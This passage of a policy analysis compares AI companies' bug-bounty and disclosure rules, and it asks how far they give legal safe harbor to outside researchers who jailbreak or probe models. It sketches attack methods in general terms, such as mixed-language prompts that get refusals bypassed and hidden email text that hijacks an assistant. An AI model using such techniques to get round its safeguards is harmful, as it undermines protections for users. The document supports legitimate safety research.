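It is unclear whether OpenAI still makes this promise in December 2026. OpenAI encourages "responsible vulnerability research" in its current disclosure policy but does not mention safe harbor there, and it refers readers to the bounty page for detailed rules. Its March 2026 announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty does not mention legal protection for people who study jailbreaks, and its current usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing". None of these texts revokes the 2024 promise. If the bounty rules still contain both the promise and the precedence rule, the promise should override the ban. If OpenAI has removed them, outsiders who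 study jailbreaks have lost the clearest protection it had published for them.

A careful researcher would ask OpenAI to confirm its position in writing, but may not get an answer. OpenAI did not reply when Longpre and colleagues emailed to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy.

### What a company pays for and what it protects

OpenAI could refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still protect the people who studied them, because a safe harbor describes the conduct a company will tolerate, whether or not the findings are on its reward list.

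If a company protects only research that finds the kinds of flaws it rewards, a researcher cannot know in advance whether her work is permitted, because she does not know what she will find. Suppose she tries to hijack an AI assistant through hidden text in an email, which several bounties accept, but only gets it to write abuse. Her work would then be forbidden because of its result. Meta's promise of protection had this weakness. According to Longpre and colleagues, it covered "in-scope activities", which for the Llama 2 model meant privacy and security issues such as extracting training data. It would have covered a prompt that revealed someone's personal record but not one that produced hate speech.

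The largest survey of these policies suggests the gap is common. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products, including model developers, makers of AI applications and sellers of machine-learning tools. They searched security contact files, bounty platforms and company websites, and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

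Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had some form of safe harbor clause, which offers researchers legal protection, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI. But only three of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Piao and colleagues did not report how many safe harbors covered subjects that the company had excluded, so it is unclear from their figures how many jailbreak researchers had protection. They also point out that a company with a general policy may accept AI reports without saying so. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

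The survey put OpenAI and Cohere in a group of eight "back channel" companies, which pay nothing for reports about AI behavior but accept them through a separate form, mailbox or feedback button. These channels are useful to a researcher who wants a problem fixed, but they give her no legal protection, because a company can accept her report and still treat the testing as a breach of contract.

Developers sometimes pay selected people well for jailbreaks. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a bounty on biological risks into a permanent private program and doubled its top reward to $50,000. That top reward is for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Acceptance presumably authorizes them to attack the model on those questions,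 but it gives no permission to people outside the program who want to study other subjects.

### HackerOne's template for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne offered companies a standard safe harbor for AI research that keeps protection separate from payment. Companies on its platform could already adopt one for security research, which dates from 2022, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) explains. A company can adopt either or both. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, gave the reason for the new one in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. She said the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy had reassured security researchers, but "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

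HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, but replaces "security flaw or vulnerability" with "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Without the word "security", the definition also covers jailbreaks and bad advice. "Unintended outcome" extends it to behavior that involves no attack, such as a biased ranking. HackerOne also drops the word "solely" from the department's requirement that testing be the researcher's only purpose, so a doctoral student who also wants a publication has less reason to worry about her motives.

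HackerOne kept the department's rule about avoiding harm and its condition that findings must serve mainly to make the tested system or its users safer. The language study easily meets that condition because people who ask the chatbot questions in that language are its users. The hiring study mainly helps job applicants, who may never use the chatbot, so it qualifies only if a fairer ranking counts as making the system itself safer. That reading is plausible but not certain.

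A company that adopts the template makes three promises:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypasses technical protections on the model.
- If someone else takes legal action against her, it will make known on request that she acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

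The 2024 proposal also included the exemption and the statement on her behalf, but the commitment not to report her is new. HackerOne does not specify who a company might report her to, though it would most likely be the police or prosecutors.

The template applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A travel agency that builds its chatbot on another developer's model can authorize tests of its own product, but it cannot authorize an attack on that developer's model. A researcher may also lose her protection for conduct such as withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data or copying a model to build a competitor. The exemption from the terms removes one ground for suspending her account, but the company makes no explicit promises about accounts, such as lifting rate limits or restoring access.

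HackerOne tells companies that adopting the template does not change a program's scope, which still depends on the systems they list. A company could therefore keep jailbreaks off its reward list and still protect people who look for them. But the promise about bypassing technical protections refers to "the AI system in scope", so a company might argue that it does not apply to a model it has not listed.

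HackerOne says the template is in line with several published recommendations, including those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Piao and colleagues summarize the reforms researchers in this field have called for as standardized reporting, legal protections and "supply-chain relays". Of these, HackerOne's template provides only legal protection.

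If the same translated question gets a bad answer from four companies' chatbots, the language researcher currently has to find four reporting channels and meet four sets of requirements. A common report format would let her write the problem up once. A relay system would pass her report from the company whose product gave the bad answer to the company whose model produced it. Piao and colleagues recommend a simple version of this relay, in which companies that build on other developers' models either forward such reports or name the models they use and direct researchers to the right policy.

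There is no clear evidence that any leading model developer has adopted HackerOne's template. SiliconANGLE and CyberScoop named no adopters when they reported the launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new programs, but a company has to select the AI version. Once a company selects it, a badge appears on the program's page, and only HackerOne's staff can turn the AI version off.

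Anthropic runs its public bounty on HackerOne and could adopt the AI safe harbor template in its settings. The field for it is empty in the record of Anthropic's May 7, 2026 policy, but so are the fields for the older safe harbor and several unrelated settings, so this does not prove Anthropic declined the template. The policy's text is better evidence that it did, because it contains Anthropic's own safe harbor instead of HackerOne's wording. OpenAI ran its 2024 bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, so it had no such setting, but it could still copy the wording.

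### Anthropic's requirement of prior authorization

In a section on platform abuse, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products without Anthropic's prior authorization. The prohibition includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and the policy gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples.

The word "intentionally" in Anthropic's clause protects people who come across a harmful answer by accident, but not safety researchers who mean to get past the guardrails. Anthropic adds that triggering one of its automatic blocks is not by itself a sign of a violation, and it invites users to report outputs they think are biased or harmful. The word "prior" rules out approval after the fact. Cohere's old note allowed testers to attack first and report afterwards, but under Anthropic's clause the attack is still a breach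 even if the tester reports it promptly and in full. The clause does not explain who can grant authorization or how to ask for it.

Anthropic gives security researchers more freedom elsewhere in the same policy. Its ban on breaking into computer systems exempts work that the system's owner has authorized and work within the scope of an authorized bug bounty or disclosure policy. This exception applies only to "this section", so it does not cover the ban on jailbreaking. A researcher may use Claude, Anthropic's model, to look for vulnerabilities in another company's website under that company's published rules, but needs Anthropic's approval to look for ways around Claude's refusals.

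The language researcher may be breaking Anthropic's rules even if translating a question does not count as bypassing a guardrail. Anthropic separately forbids customers to use its products for "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm, and that ban has no exception for authorized research. Anthropic is unlikely to enforce the ban against someone whose tests it has approved, but the researcher would be safer asking for an authorization that mentions suicide and self-harm.

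### One jailbreak study under each text

Suppose a doctoral student and her supervisor want to know whether prompts that mix two languages get chatbots to answer requests they normally refuse. They collect 300 such requests, about phishing, hate speech and self-harm. They send each one ten times in English alone and ten times in mixed form, for 6,000 answers in total. They pay for their own accounts and avoid other people's data. They plan to send the developer their prompts and results, and to publish the success rate three months later. They also want to train a filter on the harmful answers so that others can block similar text.

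| Text | Does it allow the study? | Promise not to sue | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, template of January 2026 | Yes, at a company that has adopted it | Yes | Up to the company |
| OpenAI, bounty rules of July 2024 | Yes, under rules written for security testing | Yes | Only in very limited cases |
| Cohere, early guidelines | Yes, but probably not the filter | No | None mentioned |
| Cohere, usage policy of November 2024 | Only with specific authorization, unless the disclosure policy permits it | None in the usage policy | None mentioned |
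| Anthropic, current usage policy | Only with prior authorization | None in the usage policy | Private program on biological threats only |

The study fits HackerOne's wording best. The researchers are testing for an unintended outcome, they keep the harmful answers to themselves, and both the paper and the filter serve to make users safer. The main limitation is that the template protects research "reported to us while this program is active". The researchers should therefore report their results even if the mixed prompts fail every time, and they risk losing protection if the company closes its program before they finish. HackerOne warns companies against tying protection to the submission of a report, because this leaves the status of earlier work uncertain, but its own template does not entirely avoid the problem.

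Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the study is "model issues research", and the researchers would have safe harbor if they followed the policy. However, some of the policy's instructions seem to conflict. OpenAI told researchers to use Bugcrowd for all communication about vulnerabilities, but to report model issues through a separate form instead. It also told them to test only systems that were in scope, while declaring model issues "strictly out of scope". OpenAI probably meant that researchers could test a product such as ChatGPT but would not be rewarded for jailbreaking it, which would make these instructions compatible.

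The publication date could cause more trouble. OpenAI required researchers to keep "vulnerability details" confidential until its security team authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the researchers need OpenAI's approval before publishing the paper; otherwise they can publish when they like. Waiting would be safer, because the promise of safe harbor depends on complying with the rule.

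Cohere's old note allowed the attack, but its conditions suited a single bad answer better than an experiment. If the mixed prompts worked a third of the time, they would produce about 1,000 answers that broke the guidelines. Cohere wanted such answers "reported immediately", but didn't explain whether a tester had to send each one as it appeared or could send them all at the end. The only use Cohere allowed was documenting the attack. The paper would qualify, but read literally, the note forbade training a filter on the answers, although the filter is the part of the project most likely to prevent harm. Under the current policy, the researchers would have to email Cohere and wait for a reply before sending any prompts.

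The student and her supervisor would also need Anthropic's approval first, and the company's established route does not fit their study. Its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program gives participants a free version of its model for authorized red teaming, but only on biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The student and her supervisor would have to ask for separate authorization. Without it, they would breach the usage policy with the first mixed prompt they sent, whether or not it worked.

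## Who judges good faith, and by what conduct

A safe harbor covers the student and her supervisor only if they act in good faith, whichever company's rules they rely on. Companies can't observe a person's state of mind, so they define good faith partly by purpose and partly by rules of conduct that an honest tester would accept and a thief or blackmailer would not.

The Justice Department defines good faith by why someone tested a system, how they avoided harm and what they did with the results. IBM (2025) repeats this definition almost word for word in its safe harbor policy, but adds itself to those the tester must avoid harming. If "harm" includes bad publicity, an accurate but embarrassing report could count against its writer. Anthropic offers no general definition, but under its bounty policy of May 2026 it "will generally presume" good faith if a researcher follows the policy and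 agrees to ten rules. OpenAI introduced its 2024 bounty rules as a way to "distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". In its current disclosure policy, it welcomes hackers "acting in good faith" without explaining the phrase.

### What the rules require, and why

The table compares the rules of those two bounties with the *Terms & conditions* of Meta's bounty, as they stood in May 2026. All three companies wrote their rules mainly for security testing.

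| Subject | Anthropic, May 2026 | OpenAI, July 2024 | Meta, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solely to find and report a vulnerability | Research that follows the rules | No use of a flaw except for testing |
| Amount of proof | The minimum that reasonably proves the flaw exists | No specific limit | No going further to demonstrate additional risk |
| Other people's data | Avoid it, keep none, report accidental access | Stop, report, delete all copies | Stop, describe what was seen, delete it |
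| Reporting | Promptly | Promptly | No stated deadline |
| Publication | After written confirmation | After authorization, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days | After a "reasonable time" |
| Threats and demands | None allowed | None allowed | No specific rule |

The rule about a researcher's purpose separates testers from people who intend to exploit the flaw. Anthropic requires testing to be the "sole" purpose, a condition that HackerOne left out of its template for AI research.

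Anthropic's limit on proof suits testing a database better than testing a model. A single harmful answer proves that mixed-language prompts can work, but the student needs all 6,000 answers to measure how often they do. Anthropic refers only to proving that a vulnerability exists, so she might exceed the limit with her second success. Anthropic also forbids disrupting its systems, for example with tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", and an automated study might do that.

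Rules about data protect customers, who never agreed to the test. A company can waive its own legal claims against a researcher but not its customers' claims. If a researcher accesses customer data, the company may also have to decide whether to report it to regulators, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable breach. Microsoft tells researchers who come across data by accident to stop immediately, notify its security team, delete the data and share it with nobody. Meta warns that continuing to access such data may show a lack of good faith. It also requires testers to get the owner's written consent before interacting with anyone else's account.

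Anthropic's version says testers may not "retain any data that you collect". Applied literally to model research, this would stop the student from keeping the chatbot's answers. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, because it wrote the rule for flaws in its infrastructure.

Prompt reporting lets engineers start fixing a flaw, and confidentiality keeps attackers from learning about it in the meantime. Reporting is also good evidence of a researcher's motive, since someone who wanted to exploit the flaw would have little reason to tell the company about it.

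The ban on threats targets extortion. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require reports to be unconditional, so a researcher may accept a bounty but may not demand payment as a condition of revealing the flaw. It is less clear whether she may announce a fixed publication date. Anthropic bans threats to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner", and it could regard any date it had not approved as irresponsible.

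Anthropic's last rule, which requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws "at all times", is partly circular. Many researchers want a safe harbor because they cannot tell whether anti-hacking law permits their test.

### The company decides alone

Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, and its safe harbor promise likewise depends on "our sole determination". Meta promises not to sue or file a complaint with law enforcement if it "determines in its sole discretion" that the researcher complied with its terms "in all respects". In 2024, Longpre and colleagues criticized both companies for such clauses, and both have kept them.

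Meta's clause is slightly less strict than it looks, because the company also promises not to take legal action over "clear accidental or good faith violations". GitHub, which hosts software projects, makes a similar promise. Anthropic does not, although people who follow every rule can take some reassurance from its presumption of good faith.

HackerOne's record of an older Anthropic disclosure program marks it as protected by the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, the platform's template for security research. HackerOne's guide to the template advises that good faith "should not be unilaterally determined by an organization", but the program's text gave Anthropic sole discretion to judge it. In a dispute, the researcher could have cited the safe harbor while Anthropic cited the program's text. Anthropic closed the program to new reports in May 2026.

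A company could give four reasons for judging good faith itself. An attack can do damage within minutes, so someone has to judge it immediately. The company has the logs and the account history. Malicious users would study any fixed test and pass themselves off as researchers. Finally, a safe harbor is voluntary, and a company might promise less if outsiders could decide what the promise covers.

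The need for speed justifies closing an account but has little to do with lawsuits, which a company can consider for months. The logs are a good reason to consult the company, but it could show them to a neutral reviewer. The last premise is plausible, and some companies might withdraw their promises. But a promise gives a researcher little protection if the company can decide after reading her results that the promise never applied. A company is most tempted to do this when the results embarrass it.

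The worry about impostors is harder to answer. *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), by lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes their 2018 request that Facebook let journalists and researchers collect data automatically and create test accounts for studies that served the public and respected privacy. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

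### A test of conduct after the fact

The Knight First Amendment Institute drafted a bill that would protect projects rather than particular people, so nobody would need to identify good people in advance. A project would qualify if its purpose was to inform the public about a matter of public concern, if it took reasonable measures to protect users' privacy, and if it did not materially burden the platform. Researchers could use the information they collected only for that purpose. Anyone could rely on the law, but if a platform sued them, they would have to prove in court that they had met the conditions.

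The lawyers left "journalist" and "researcher" undefined for several reasons. People without formal credentials do much of the useful work. The terms are hard to define, and whoever applied a definition would gain power over the research. A narrow definition might also violate the First Amendment.

The argument answers Facebook only if the required conduct leaves evidence a court can examine and a malicious user has to break at least one condition to get what he wants. If both are true, posing as a researcher gains him nothing, because he loses protection as soon as he sells the data or hides the flaw. Longpre and colleagues borrowed this reasoning for their legal safe harbor.

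Judging good faith by conduct works well for stolen data but less well for dangerous knowledge. Suppose someone who wants instructions for a weapon finds a jailbreak, reads the answer, reports the jailbreak the same day and tells nobody else. He has followed every rule that others can check, and he still has the instructions. A court would have little evidence of his bad purpose.

The Knight First Amendment Institute also pointed to American health privacy law, which allows research on very sensitive medical records, and to a proposal by European legislators to give vetted researchers access to platform data. These examples show that a legal system can separate research from abuse. But the European proposal relied on checking researchers beforehand, which the Institute's own bill avoided.

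*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of independent audits for leading AI companies, also favors judging conduct after testing. It recommends safe harbors that would protect people from lawsuits and account suspensions only if they could show that they had tested under disclosed rules, reported responsibly, and neither taken nor misused sensitive information. The paper also warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm within the scope of an audit.

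HackerOne recommends that the company and the researcher first try to agree, without going to court, on whether the researcher acted in good faith. If they cannot agree, they should look to "best practices and standards". HackerOne also recommends that the company not withdraw protection retroactively once it applies. It does not name anyone to settle the matter if the two sides also disagree about best practice.

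A judge who looked for an established custom in AI research might not find one. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had widely varying impressions of basic norms, such as whether to notify a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that worked. Court is also expensive, and the Knight Institute's lawyers acknowledged that few researchers can risk a case against a large company. Still, an objective test could help researchers who never go to court, because a company's lawyers would have to consider whether their legal threat would hold up.

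### Review before the work begins

Researchers would rather know before they start whether their work will count as good faith. Some companies already select researchers in advance, but they make those decisions themselves. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI picks members of its red teaming network from applicants and can choose which members receive assignments. Anthropic also decides who may join its jailbreak bounty.

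Longpre and colleagues sketched a more independent arrangement, in which researchers would register their plans. The language researcher would give her name, API key, university and colleagues, list the forbidden subjects she meant to test, and set out a timeline. If a classifier later flagged her account, the company's staff would look up the registration and check three things:

- whether she belongs to a recognized research institution
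- whether the flagged prompts match the subjects and dates she registered
- whether there is evidence that she broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing too early

If she passed and the company still had concerns, it could suspend her account and explain why to her supervisor or institution. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days. The authors suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, help negotiate the list of acceptable institutions. The company would still make the first decision, but it would have to judge her conduct against a plan written before the dispute.

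Accreditation would vet auditors rather than their plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes basic credentials in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Graduate students and professors could train for them. An oversight body could revoke an auditor's credentials. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that supervises financial auditors. To keep the industry from capturing this body, its board would include many people from outside AI and auditing.

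In advance review, a reviewer with no stake in the result can prevent harm that a court could only assess later, and can give the researcher some certainty. This works better than a conduct test in the case of the man who wants weapon instructions, since a reviewer could refuse him or limit what he may extract. But review takes time, and a fixed plan doesn't suit exploratory red teaming well, because a tester often discovers what to try next from the last failure. Requiring affiliation with a recognized institution would also exclude people like the artist who tested Midjourney.

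Advance review therefore seems worth the delay for a few subjects, mainly weapons and illegal images, where the output itself may be harmful. For the hiring study and most work on jailbreaks, judging conduct afterward excludes fewer people who do useful work. Under either approach, a company could still suspend an account in an emergency, but it would not have the final say on whether the researcher acted in good faith.

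### Exclusions by person and by purpose

Several companies exclude researchers because of who they are or where they live, regardless of their conduct. Anthropic requires that a researcher not appear on any sanctions list or live in a country "that has been sanctioned by the United States Government". Meta excludes people who live in, or send reports from, countries under American export sanctions or other trade restrictions, and gives Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea as examples. Under Google's *Bonus Awards Rules*, the company cannot receive reports from people in such territories or reward them.

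Sanctions can make it illegal for an American company to pay someone. That explains why the company would exclude them from a bounty, but it doesn't explain as well why Anthropic made this exclusion one of its conditions for presuming good faith. A doctoral student in Tehran could follow all the conduct rules and still fail this condition, even though where she lives is not evidence of her motives. The exclusion also matters for safety, because if the language researcher's language is spoken mainly in a sanctioned country, the people best able to test models in it lack protection.

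A researcher may also live where a company does not offer its model. If she borrows an account from a friend abroad, she violates OpenAI's rule that testers use only their own accounts, and she may break the terms of service before she starts testing.

Meta bars its employees and contractors, employees' immediate families, anyone who lives with an employee or one of those relatives, and anyone under 14 from taking part. The family rule is presumably meant to stop an employee from passing a bug to a sister and sharing the reward. That is a reason to refuse payment, but Meta makes the rule a condition of taking part, and its safe harbor requires compliance with all the terms. An employee's sister who finds a flaw therefore cannot count on the safe harbor, even if she wants no money.

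Exclusions based on purpose fit a good-faith test more easily, because good faith is defined partly by purpose. For example, HackerOne warns against copying a model to build a competing product, which keeps a rival from passing off such copying as research.

Purpose can also widen what a company permits. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. They say it allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in Google's products, but they do not say that it protects them from legal action.

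### A rival, a journalist, an early publisher and an auditor

If an engineer at one AI laboratory finds and reports a jailbreak in a competitor's chatbot, none of the companies' conduct rules disqualifies her because of her employer. Anthropic encourages researchers to work with other AI organizations, and asks them to send separate reports if a flaw affects several. OpenAI itself looks for flaws in other companies' software and reports them under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, so it could hardly object to the practice as such.

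Her difficulty is how her employer uses the finding. A private report followed by a joint fix would meet HackerOne's condition that findings mainly serve safety, but an advertisement about the competitor's weak safeguards probably would not. If the competitor alone decides whether she acted in good faith, it has a commercial reason to assume she did not. A neutral judge could look at whom she told first and when.

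The companies' definitions fail more seriously for a journalist. Suppose he prompts an image generator for pictures that closely resemble film scenes, and plans to publish them as evidence that its developer trained it on copyrighted work. He isn't testing for the "sole purpose" of reporting a vulnerability, as Anthropic requires. HackerOne's broader phrase "unintended outcome" might cover the copied images, but his article mainly helps the films' owners, who are neither the system nor its users. He would also lose some of his independence if he let the developer control when the story appears.

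Companies have treated this kind of work as hostile. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification, according to Longpre and colleagues. They also note that Meta's license for Llama 2 ends a user's access if the model's outputs become part of intellectual property litigation. The developer could easily mistake the journalist for someone preparing a lawsuit, and his evidence might help one. The Knight Institute's test would suit him much better, because it protects work that informs the public about a matter of public concern. But the Institute wrote its bill for social media platforms, so an AI version would need new wording.

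In the third case, a researcher reports a jailbreak, hears nothing useful for four months and publishes. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly and asks "only" to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them to reveal nothing, not even that the flaw exists, until they have written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. If those rules apply to her jailbreak, she has broken them. OpenAI's 2024 rules made 90 days a target for authorizing release, so she still could not publish without authorization if the company missed it. Meta asks only for a "reasonable time", which Meta would judge, and four months might well be enough.

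Companies give themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's software than they give outside researchers. Meta sets a 90-day disclosure window that it "might agree" to extend, and OpenAI respects other companies' disclosure processes "subject to exceptions". A fair test of good faith would allow researchers similar exceptions and consider what they published. Reporting that a chatbot's safeguards fail in one language warns its users, but including a list of working prompts also helps attackers.

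*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide what material to withhold. The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If someone contests a decision to withhold material, a second committee would review it, and at least half its members would have to be new. The proposal applies to research groups restricting their own findings and would need changing before it could settle a dispute with a developer, but it shows that a deadlock over publication can be resolved without simply letting either side decide.

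Finally, an auditor collects 50,000 answers from a commercial chatbot and trains a small model on them to see whether the chatbot's biases pass to models that learn from it. A competitor copying the chatbot would begin much the same way, so the company's monitoring may not be able to tell them apart. Under HackerOne's template, they differ because the competitor is building a competing product. The auditor should qualify because she does not plan to sell the small model, and what she learns could make the chatbot's users safer if the developer corrects the bias.

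Her position would weaken if she released the model for anyone to download, because others could then build products on it regardless of her intent. It would be stronger if she published only measurements, kept the model on a university server and deleted it afterwards. She can decide all this before she collects any answers, so her study is a good candidate for advance review. HackerOne tells researchers to ask the company first when they think their conduct may fall outside the definition. She would be wise to ask, and to include her plan for storing and deleting the model.

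## What a promise not to sue covers and how binding it is

A company that regrets letting a researcher test its model could bring three main claims against her. It could claim that she violated the CFAA by accessing its computers without authorization, violated Section 1201 by bypassing a digital lock, or breached its terms of service. These claims rest on different legal grounds, so a promise that rules out one may leave the others open.

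The open project disclose.io has written a model clause, *Safe Harbor*, that deals with all three. Any company can add the clause to its disclosure policy for free. According to the project's home page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, lawyers have reviewed its safe harbor framework.

### The parts of the model clause

A company that adopts the clause declares that research under its policy is authorized under "any applicable anti-hacking laws". This protects researchers more than a promise not to sue. The CFAA prohibits access without authorization, so a researcher who had permission did not violate it, no matter who brings the case. If the company had only promised not to sue, a prosecutor could still argue that the researcher lacked permission.

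In the same sentence, the company agrees not to "initiate or support" legal action over accidental violations made in good faith. Without this clause, a researcher who reported a flaw two days late might lose all her protection. The word "support" also bars the company from volunteering to help anyone else sue her over such a mistake.

The company also waives any claim that the researcher circumvented its technical controls. This requires a separate waiver because Section 1201 depends on the copyright owner's consent, while the CFAA depends on permission to use the computer. For example, a developer might encrypt a small model inside a phone app. A researcher needs nobody's permission to use her own phone, but if she breaks the encryption to test the model for bias, she may violate Section 1201, and a waiver of hacking claims alone would not protect her.

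The clause also exempts her from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with the research. Without this exemption, a company could keep its promise about both statutes and still sue her for breach of contract. She would also have two documents from the same company, one permitting the test and the other forbidding it, and no way to tell which one prevailed.

An AI company that copied this exemption unchanged would exempt only "security research". The language study and the hiring study involve no security flaw, so the company could argue that its terms still applied to them. Longpre and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 proposal by waiving the terms for "model research".

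If a third party takes legal action against a researcher who followed the policy, the company will make it known that she complied. A judge might give that statement real weight, since the owner of a system usually knows best whether it gave permission. But the company does not offer to pay her lawyer. Longpre and colleagues described their proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, which in law normally means covering someone's losses, but none of the commitments they drafted would require a company to do that.

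Finally, the company declares that the research is lawful, helpful and done in good faith. This declaration cannot make the research lawful, but the company would have trouble contradicting it in court later. Under the policy, researchers who are unsure whether a test complies with it should submit a report before going further. This clause sets no deadline for the company to answer and does not treat silence as consent.

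### Anthropic's single promise

Anthropic's February 2025 disclosure policy makes a single promise. If Anthropic decides that a researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, the company "will not pursue any legal action because of your research or responsible disclosure".

The words "any legal action" naturally cover hacking, circumvention and contract claims, as well as claims that disclose.io does not list, such as trade secret claims. If a researcher's work falls within the policy and her only worry is a lawsuit from Anthropic, one broad promise protects her nearly as well as several narrow ones. It is doubtful that jailbreak research falls within the policy, because the policy excludes red teaming.

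The promise leaves the researcher without some protections against people other than Anthropic. Anthropic does not declare her access authorized, so the promise gives her no direct answer to a prosecutor. Anthropic also does not commit to staying out of other people's lawsuits or to speaking up for her if she faces one, and it does not waive its terms of service. If a university ethics board or a journal asked whether she had permission for the test, she could answer only that Anthropic had agreed not to sue her over it.

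Anthropic adds that the promise is "subject to Anthropic's compliance with applicable laws and legal obligations". This is probably meant for cases like a court order to hand over records. But a contract with a business customer also creates legal obligations, and Anthropic does not rule out that these could override the promise.

### What no company can promise

A company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues note that someone can be criminally liable under Section 1201 if they act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A salaried academic hardly fits that description, but someone who sells working jailbreaks might.

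A company's consent also makes no difference where generating the output is a crime, as it is for certain images in some places. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue clear guidelines for red teaming that produces illegal content and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for it. They thought a reliable safe harbor might need legislation, but that a policy statement could serve in the meantime, as the Justice Department's did for security research.

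Other companies can also still sue. The disclose.io clause, like HackerOne's template, binds only the organization that adopts it, and researchers cannot always tell who operates the system they are testing. Anthropic excludes systems that belong to its contractors and service providers, "even where under an Anthropic domain", so its promise may not cover a system at an Anthropic web address.

People with no connection to the system may also have claims. If the journalist from the earlier example got an image generator to imitate film scenes and published the pictures, the film studio could bring a copyright claim against him even if the developer had promised not to sue. He might have a good defense because he was reporting on the imitation, but he could not rely on the developer's safe harbor.

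### Policies that change

Anthropic reserves the right to change its disclosure policy at any time by publishing a new version with a new date, and it does not promise notice. Companies do make such changes. Cohere has removed its permission for adversarial attacks from its usage policy, and OpenAI's wording on model research seems to have changed within months.

Anthropic gives some protection to past work. Flaws reported before a policy update "will remain subject to the then-current policy in effect", which most naturally means the policy in force when the researcher reported them. But the rule depends on the date of the report, not the date of the testing. Suppose the student and her supervisor run their tests in January, Anthropic narrows its safe harbor in February, and they report in March. The wording suggests that Anthropic could judge their January tests under the February policy.

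The disclose.io clause has no rule about changes to the policy. It refers to research "conducted under this policy", which favors applying the version in force when the research was done. A company could remove the doubt by adding a sentence stating that this version applies. Until companies do so, researchers should save a dated copy of the policy before they start.

A declaration of authorization is harder for a company to take back than a promise not to sue. Whether someone had permission to use a computer in January depends on what its owner allowed in January, so the owner can withdraw permission only for future use. A promise not to sue concerns what the company does later, so the company can more easily argue that it is free to change its mind.

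### Whether a court would enforce the promise

How a court would treat an AI company's safe harbor has to be inferred largely from ordinary contract law. A promise normally binds if the other side gives something in return. A researcher can argue that she did this by testing within the company's limits, reporting what she found and keeping quiet until the company was ready, in exchange for the protection it offered.

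The company could argue that it never committed itself. Contract law treats a promise as illusory if the person who made it remains free to decide whether to keep it. A safe harbor comes close to being illusory if the company can change it at any time and decide whether it applies.

The researcher may also have an argument that doesn't require a contract, called promissory estoppel. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law for judges and lawyers, a court may enforce a promise if the person who made it should reasonably have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The doctrine fits safe harbors well because companies publish them so that outsiders will feel safe reporting flaws. The researcher would have to show that the promise influenced what she did, so someone who read the policy only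 after finishing the tests would have a weaker case.

Phrases such as "in our sole determination" weaken both arguments but probably do not defeat them. Relying on a promise is less reasonable when it depends on the other side's opinion, but American courts often require a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. If a researcher followed every rule and Anthropic called her dishonest only because her findings embarrassed it, a court might well reject that judgment.

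A researcher would still have to go to court to find out whether the safe harbor promise is binding, which is what she wanted it to prevent. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so she could win and still end up much poorer. The promise is therefore most useful before a case starts. A company's lawyers will hesitate to threaten someone who can cite the company's published promise, and other researchers would probably stop reporting flaws to a company that broke it.

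### The copyright ruling of 2024

Researchers have also asked for protection that does not depend on any company. One form is a three-year exemption from Section 1201's ban on circumvention, available where the ban harms, or is likely to harm, lawful uses of copyrighted works. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including research on bias.

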